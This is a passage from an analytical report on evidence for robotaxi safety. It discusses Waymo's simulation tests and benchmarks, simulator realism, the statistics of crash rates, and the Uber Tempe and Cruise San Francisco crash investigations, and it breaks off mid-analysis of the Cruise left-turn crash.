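Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover conflicts that other road users start. In these tests, Waymo compares the robotaxi with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model's reaction times come from data on human drivers who were watching the road when the conflict began. NIEON also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, which no human driver can do.

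Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested the software on more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the robotaxi had to do at least as well as the human driver model on both collisions and serious injuries. The model reacted faster in the groups with pedestrians and cyclists, so those were harder to pass. The robotaxi met the criterion, though the paper does not include the scores.

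Kusano and colleagues do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the result cannot be converted into a crash rate, and they do not attempt to do so. They also avoid filling the test with scenarios in which the model always or never avoids a crash, since these would not separate good drivers from bad ones. The result is therefore evidence of competence in difficult conflicts.

Waymo's collision count leaves out impacts that occur while the robotaxi is stationary, and the tests do not estimate the risk from other vehicles that become involved after the robotaxi has avoided the original conflict. During the turn across traffic, the robotaxi might brake for a pedestrian on the exit crossing and stop in the oncoming lane. If a car then hit it, the collision would not be counted, so the developer needs separate tests for that case.

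These results are for software from 2022. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that Waymo has since developed another reference driver, ReD. *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026) describes ReD as a simulated careful human whose reactions Waymo compares with those of its cars. Changing the reference driver changes the pass mark, so a pass against NIEON does not show that the software would pass against ReD.

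An older study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used simulation to test how the robotaxi would have driven in real fatal crashes from the area where Waymo operated. According to Claims Journal (2021), there were 72 crashes, all in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers substituted the simulated robotaxi first for the driver who started the conflict and then, where there was one, for the driver who responded to it. Waymo (2021) counted 91 simulations.

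The robotaxi avoided every crash in the 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who started the conflict. Waymo attributed this to obeying signals, giving way and choosing proper gaps. 9to5Google reported that in the other 39 simulations, it avoided 82 per cent of crashes without hard braking or an urgent manoeuvre. Waymo (2022) later said that the simulated car had avoided or mitigated every crash except those where another vehicle hit it from behind.

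The study covers the role of the driver who creates the danger, which the collision avoidance tests do not. But every crash in the study began with a human mistake, and a computer that doesn't speed or run red lights will automatically avoid many of those crashes. A sample of human crashes also leaves out those that only a robotaxi would cause, for example by stopping halfway through a turn because it wrongly predicted that another car would run a red light. Autoware made that mistake during its simulated laps and blocked the junction.

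### Arguing that a simulator is credible

Every simulated result depends on the claim that the simulator is close enough to reality for the purpose. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this claim can fail. A simulator that is more forgiving than the road hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one that is less forgiving makes engineers waste time on faults the vehicle doesn't have.

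Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, each of which may be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle is), the vehicle's physical response, and the computer and software that control it. This list is useful for checking which parts of a reported track test were real. Liu and colleagues drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around a real track, but the surrounding traffic was virtual and the software received the traffic's exact positions. Such a test can support a claim about how quickly the car clears a lane, but not about whether it detects an oncoming motorcycle.

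The vehicle's physical response is the easiest part to check. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) compares steering angle, sideways error and acceleration when the same driving software runs in a simulator and on a real road. For the turn across traffic, the developer should also compare the time taken to clear the oncoming lane. If the real car takes 0.4 seconds longer than the simulated one, an oncoming car at 50 km/h will be more than 5 metres closer than the simulation predicts.

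Realistic sensor data is harder to produce. In 2022 Waymo mostly recorded real sensor data on a test track and replayed it to new software, sometimes moving the other road users closer to create a more urgent conflict. It used fully synthetic data for scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage. Waymo also set the delay of each part of the simulated software to that part's 95th-percentile delay on the road, because a simulated car that processes data faster than the real one will brake too early.

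Waymo checked the whole simulator before each new driverless launch by repeating about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulation had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one. These checks make the simulator err towards too many collisions, which is safer than too few. But comparing totals can hide disagreement about individual scenarios, because five simulated collisions and five real ones might come from ten different scenarios.

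The track scenarios also had to use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, because the car had to be able to hit them safely. These scenarios support the simulator's results for pedestrians much better than those for oncoming cars. Other testers have used robotic platforms that carry a dummy car. Liu and colleagues sent one across the path of a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, and in a second test they used a child dummy. The Tesla avoided a collision in all five runs of each test. This shows that the method works on a track, but five passes in a test are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

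Simulated road users also have to react realistically. In a replay of recorded traffic, the car behind the robotaxi follows its recorded path even if the robotaxi brakes earlier than the original vehicle did, which can cause a rear-end crash that a real driver would have avoided. The opposite error is more dangerous for the turn across traffic. If simulated oncoming drivers always brake in time, the robotaxi can pull out into gaps that are too short and still get a perfect score.

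The same difficulty arises when a test driver takes over on a public road and engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that this requires a model of how other people would have behaved. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports such simulated contacts alongside actual ones, so some of the collisions it reports depend on that model. In 2020, Waymo held that neither simulation nor real driving was enough by itself for a confident decision to launch.

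Newer methods try to reproduce how people react just before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, whose simulated drivers increasingly brake as a collision approaches, as drivers in real crashes do. Drivers simulated by two earlier systems mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. A robotaxi tested only with those two systems might fail cases in which a real driver in the other vehicle would have prevented the crash by braking.

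A developer can identify which component causes a mismatch between simulation and reality by repeating one test and replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares software simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, mixed reality and fully real driving. Simulated images can look convincing and still cause the software to brake at a different moment than real images would. Yet only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed reported more than one category of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes.

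### Learned world models

Engineers used to build simulated streets by hand or reconstruct them from recordings. A learned world model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of video, generates them instead. Waymo (2026) announced a world model in February that is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, add road users, or change the path the robotaxi took in a recorded drive. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the data the robotaxi's sensors would have recorded.

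For the turn across traffic, Waymo's model could produce thousands of variations on one recorded junction, with fog, a hidden motorcycle or a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Reconstructions from recordings tend to become unrealistic when the simulated car strays far from the original route, but Waymo reports that its model remains realistic in those cases.

The announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated scenes match real sensor data, or how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on the road. Such figures matter more for a learned simulator than for a handmade one, because engineers cannot inspect the learned simulator's rules and it may share the pedestrian detector's blind spots. Most of the published examples show rare scenes, including a tornado and an elephant, so they reveal little about how often the car would fail on an ordinary street.

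One of the examples was a flooded cul-de-sac. Three months later Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water, and in June it recalled 3,871 for entering closed construction zones on fast roads, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026). Waymo had evidently considered floods, but being able to generate a scenario does not mean that a developer has tested enough versions of it, set the right criterion or fixed the problems the tests revealed.

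### Scenarios that nobody thought of

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo's service grows, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script to handle. A pass rate covers only the scenarios in the test, no matter how many times they are run. The developer can estimate how much is missing by comparing the test scenarios with new events from the road.

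Kusano and colleagues checked their collection of scenarios against 419 conflicts in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision. The collection did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Nearly half of the missing events were ordinary situations in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways, though in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps, but it would need another batch of events to measure how much was still missing. If the next 300 independent events were all covered, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 1 per cent of such events were not covered, although those could still be the most harmful.

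Random simulated traffic can expose failures that nobody specified in advance. During Autoware's simulated laps, another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. But a simulator can only combine the elements it contains. The only human error modeled in this one is a driver temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, so no number of laps would show how Autoware responds to a driver who sees it and waves it through the turn.

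## Crash rates from miles driven

Once a robotaxi fleet is carrying passengers, its developer can count crashes on real roads, where other drivers do things that simulators don't include. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven gives a crash rate that can be compared with the rate for human drivers. A fair comparison is hard to make, and for the most serious outcomes it requires a very large number of miles.

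### How many miles it takes

About 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025, according to *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The National Safety Council estimates a similar rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

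If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so after n miles without a death, the highest rate consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n.

To show that its death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 272 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles using the 2013 rate of 1.09. They found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and concluded that developers could not prove safety this way before launch.

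The benchmark also moves. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and against that figure the fleet would need 303 million miles. Every death raises the requirement much further:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

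A safe fleet can easily fail this test. If its true death rate were 80 per cent below the national rate, it would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 272 million miles. A test over 572 million miles would allow up to two deaths, and the same fleet would have an 87 per cent chance of passing.

Smaller improvements take far more miles to show. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing any improvement. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20 per cent improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles to show.

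Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. This is not enough to compare death rates, because Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis in cities, because it covers every kind of road and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

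### Adding what the developer knew before launch

The 3/n rule leaves out everything that engineers learned about the car before it drove its first mile. With Bayesian methods, an assessor uses that knowledge to estimate how likely different death rates are, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

The starting probabilities, called the prior, are difficult to justify. An assessor who picks a convenient mathematical curve adds unchecked assumptions, which can determine the answer when the data contain few or no deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) asks the assessor only for a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the death rate of any real car, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method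 uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

If there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets its goal, with probability θ, or its rate is just above the acceptable limit p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is:

confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For illustration, take p as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and the engineering goal as a hundredth of that.

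| Confidence before launch that the car meets its goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A developer who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs about 200 million fewer miles than the 3/n rule requires. In the last row, the road data add nothing because the assessor was already as confident as the claim requires.

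A single death can also sharply raise the number of miles required. With the floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, an example from Zhao and colleagues, the requirement in the 90 per cent row rises from 69 million miles to about 1.5 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a car that meets its goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

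Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, on verification of the car's simpler safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. Robotaxis have little such history, so θ depends mainly on the rest of the safety case. If the simulator understated the risk, the 90 per cent was too high, and so is the final confidence.

The method also assumes that the death rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. For a new software version or a new country, Zhao and colleagues use a joint prior for the old and new rates, so the developer must justify a belief about how the two are related. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's creators accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

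### Waymo's figures

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on a public website. The comparison uses rider-only miles, which are miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. The data to June 2026 cover 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The benchmark is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

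| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

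The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. Waymo shows its own intervals as charts. The intervals here come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's crash counts that treats the benchmark as known, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The count of serious injuries could rise, because Waymo takes this outcome from police reports and lists a case as unknown if the report has not arrived.

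The results for intersections and pedestrians, the situations that matter most for a turn across traffic, are among the best in the table. They were similar three months earlier, at 220.6 million miles, when Waymo reported 13 injury crashes at intersections against a benchmark of 340, and six with pedestrians against a benchmark of 81.

Earlier studies found similar reductions. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury, and a study at 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covered data to September 2025. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. The agreement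 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because each update of Waymo's website includes all the earlier miles.

Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes differs between cities mostly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, although its own cars had slightly fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. Using a different benchmark can change these percentages a great deal.

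### How the human benchmark is made

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and with estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

One adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark by nearly half. It does not make this adjustment to the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

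The other adjustment is for location. Suppose people drive 20 per cent of their miles downtown, where there are six crashes per million miles, and the rest in suburbs, where there are two. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives half its miles downtown, the fair benchmark for its fleet is 4. A robotaxi crash rate of one per million miles is then 75 per cent below the benchmark instead of 64 per cent. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

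The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to the benchmark look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

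Even a fair benchmark doesn't show what would have happened without robotaxis. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure assumes that every robotaxi mile replaced a mile by an average driver, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips.

### How well the comparison survives the objections

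Critics can reasonably object to the adjustment for unreported crashes, because it is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes is about 74 per cent instead of 82, and the reduction for pedestrians is about 89 per cent instead of 93.

Empty cars are a more serious problem because a robotaxi with nobody inside can crash without injuring an occupant, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that companies reported to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a 2021 federal rule that requires them to report crashes involving automated driving. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 44 per cent of those with someone in the car caused an injury, compared with 14 per cent of those with an empty car. The figure for comparable human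 crashes was 66 per cent. Jang concludes that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap in severity.

Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent, which is good evidence that the cars have fewer severe crashes. But empty cars could still be lowering the injury figure. If they had produced injuries as often as occupied ones, Waymo would have had roughly 56 per cent more injury crashes, based on Jang's shares, and the reduction would be about 72 per cent.

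Newer human-driven cars are a stricter comparison, because the benchmark for all human-driven cars includes old vehicles without automatic emergency braking. In their study of insurance claims, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared the robotaxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The robotaxis had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven cars, which implies that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer claims than average.

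These objections could all be right. Together, removing the reporting adjustment, allowing for empty cars and lowering the benchmark by a fifth leave a reduction in injury crashes of about 50 per cent. This is a rough estimate from datasets that do not match exactly, but it suggests that the reduction is real and that 82 per cent may be too high. For pedestrian crashes, allowing for empty cars makes little difference, and the other two changes still leave a reduction of about 86 per cent.

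Other critics compare the fleet with professional drivers. A since-retracted report from Hunter College in New York found that Waymo's cars had serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the rate of the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The analysis also relied on only three such crashes by Waymo, a count so small that the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 4.4. Professional drivers are still a sensible benchmark for a taxi service, but Waymo says that no public source gives their crashes and mileage for a wide range of outcomes.

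City death totals cannot show how safe Waymo's robotaxis are, because the fleet is too small. Streetsblog (2026) points out that road deaths have not fallen in cities where Waymo operates, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But between 2021 and 2024, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in its four cities, while people drove 222 billion. Even perfect robotaxis would have changed the total in Phoenix by far less than one death, so the figures are a better argument against expecting a small fleet to make a city safe.

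### The independent check

Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies. Journals have peer-reviewed the methods, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation, but Waymo chose which outcomes to measure and supplied the mileage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes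 was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The difference between cities was much larger. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the robotaxis had driven few miles, they crashed 4 per cent more often than human drivers. Waymo's figure of 90 per cent for San Francisco covers only injury crashes, includes later years and uses a benchmark weighted towards the streets where its cars drive. Both figures can be correct, so a claim about San Francisco has to specify the outcome and the benchmark.

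IIHS compared Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported with human crashes that people did report. About half of all human crashes go unreported, so this biases the comparison against Waymo. The companies write the crash descriptions themselves and may leave things out, which would bias it in Waymo's favour. In a similar exercise, Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions. The companies had named a police agency in 512 reports, but in 46 per cent of these the model classified the crash as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. If IIHS had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes because of similar omissions, the true reduction would be about 36 per cent.

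IIHS reached its result independently, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's website lists IIHS's chief research officer among the company's research partners. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the finding but objects to the acceptance criterion, calling "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard".

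### What other operators publish

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS, Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and ten involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. These include crashes with a safety driver on board. Calculating Zoox's crash rate also requires its mileage. Its rate would be one crash per million miles if it had driven ten million miles, slightly better than Waymo's driverless rate of 1.3, but nearly eight times Waymo's if it had driven only one million.

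The crash reports are also inconsistent. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would yield 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Until a June 2025 amendment to the reporting rules, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so a fall in minor crashes after that date may only reflect the new threshold.

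Jang works around the missing mileage data by comparing the share of driverless and human-driven crashes that each crash type accounts for. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless crashes as for human-driven ones. If Waymo's overall crash rate is 68 per cent lower than human drivers' and its crashes follow the same pattern, its rate for this type would be about 85 to 93 per cent lower.

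That estimate is rough, because the language model assigned the crash types and matched the companies' structured data in only 74 per cent of the cases Jang could check. As a test, Jang counted every crash with a left turn or U-turn as a turn across another vehicle's path. These turns still made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones in the main comparisons, but a larger share after Jang adjusted the human data to resemble the places where driverless cars operate.

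### One manoeuvre, one release, one city

Waymo's crash data strongly support the claim that, averaged over five cities, vehicles running its past software injured people less often per mile than human drivers did. The safety case also has to support narrower claims.

The claim about turning across traffic is one of them. The 15 injury crashes at intersections may include crashes in which the robotaxi turned in front of another car, another car turned in front of the robotaxi, or a driver ran a red light. Jang's category also mixes turns by the robotaxi with turns by the other vehicle. A crash rate per mile can also fall because the cars make the turn less often. A fleet that replaced nine out of ten such turns with detours could have up to 90 per cent fewer of these crashes without making the turn any more safely.

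The developer needs the number of collisions per turn, and Waymo may already have enough data to calculate it. If its cars turned across traffic once every 5 kilometres, 271.3 million miles would include about 87 million turns. That is more than the 60 million collision-free turns needed to show that a fleet meets the illustrative collision budget. Waymo does not give the number of turns on its website, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

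The crash counts also leave out some of the harm that a badly placed stop can cause. For example, a robotaxi might stop halfway through a turn, and an oncoming driver might swerve around it and hit a cyclist. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, which keeps the comparison fair because police records would not list such a car either. Jang found that in crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human drivers. The statistics do not show whether the car had braked to avoid the crash or was standing where it should not have been.

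The evidence on pedestrians is stronger because the crashes counted are the kind the claim is about, but seven injury crashes are too few to show whether children or wheelchair users are at greater risk than other people.

A new software release is harder to judge because Waymo combines the data from all its versions. Waymo correctly replies that recent miles dominate the total, since more than half were driven after September 2025. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June ones gives about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, which is 83 per cent below the benchmark of about 161. There is therefore no sign that the average obscures a recent decline in safety.

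Waymo could not use the same data to detect a fault in one release quickly. Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles is about one every 39 million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, Waymo would need about 360 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of confidence. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would take 21 months to drive that far, and it would probably have replaced the software long before then.

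The similar rates in the existing five cities suggest that the cars' performance carries over from one place to another. But Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the average is almost no evidence of how the cars would do in a Denver winter. Evidence from a new city accumulates quickly for common outcomes. If human drivers there have three injury crashes per million miles, a million miles without one would show that the robotaxis do better. For pedestrian injuries, at the average benchmark rate, it would take nearly nine million miles without one, and the cars in Atlanta had not driven that far by June 2026. Until they do, other evidence has to support the claim that the car does not hit pedestrians in that city.

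## What crash investigations showed about the arguments

An investigator can trace a collision back through the sensor records, the software's decisions and the company's procedures to find which step in the safety argument was wrong, which a crash rate can't show. Public records make this possible for three crashes. One involved an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, and two involved robotaxis from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023. The claims examined here are ones a safety case would have needed, not quotations from the companies' documents.

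### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published this sequence from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

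| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the ADS took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stay still, then drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Drive along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stay still, then ride along the next lane |
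| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman from about 107 metres away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only while it classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

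The car was nearly 50 metres away when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits, ignoring brake delay, so a correct prediction at that moment could still have prevented the crash.

A safety case would have claimed that Uber's car does not hit pedestrians in its ODD. The design relied on the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, which Uber had reason to know was false. Its operators had to watch for jaywalkers when they trained on a closed course, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road, but Uber did not use this knowledge when it designed the software.

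Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's limitations. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard stops for false alarms. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

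Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated its braking system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

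The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. A safety case has to address both, because people who supervise a machine that rarely needs help predictably stop paying attention. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. The car nominally had two safeguards, but they were not independent, because the software left emergencies to an operator who was relying on the software.

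Uber's driving record gave little warning of this. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months they had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them. None involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, with software that kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for jaywalking and braked immediately in an emergency. Uber kept Volvo's braking system on, put two people in each car and limited the tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

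### Uber's safety case framework

In July 2019 Uber's self-driving unit published a safety case framework, which Aurora later adopted. *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (Sherwood, 2019) announced it on a mailing list for safety engineers, whose members disagreed about its value. Martin (2019) credited Uber with publishing it without a regulator's order, when other developers had written only marketing material about safety. Hunter (2019) welcomed the publication but noted that it contained only the first layers, with summarized goals and no supporting strategy or context. Hunter also found a conflict in the security goals, which relied on over-the-air updates to close vulnerabilities quickly, although an update can make a car less safe.

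Another member of the list objected that the framework meant little without an explicit statement of the environment the car was designed for. The Tempe crash supports this objection. A developer can adopt a broad goal such as safe driving in normal operation without writing down how it expects pedestrians to behave. If Uber had been required to state that pedestrians on its test route use the crosswalks, its own operators could have corrected that assumption.

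### San Francisco, 2022: a left turn in front of an oncoming car

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi started an unprotected left turn on a green light at Geary Boulevard and Spruce Street. The day before, California had given Cruise permission to commercialise its robotaxi service, according to NBC San Diego. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns.

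According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the ADS predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The Prius instead went straight and hit the right rear of the robotaxi. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Investigating California Crash Involving Cruise Self-Driving Taxi* reports that occupants of both vehicles had minor injuries.

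The safety case for this turn must claim that the ADS predicts what oncoming vehicles will do and that it recovers if a prediction fails. Both claims were false here. The ADS assumed that a car in a turning lane would turn, but the speed of the Prius suggested that it wouldn't. If a driver can take that corner at 15 mph, slowing to that speed from 40 mph at 4 metres per second squared takes about 34 metres, so a car still doing 40 mph any closer than that is probably going straight on. Cruise's report gives no distances, so outsiders can't tell how early the ADS should have changed its prediction.

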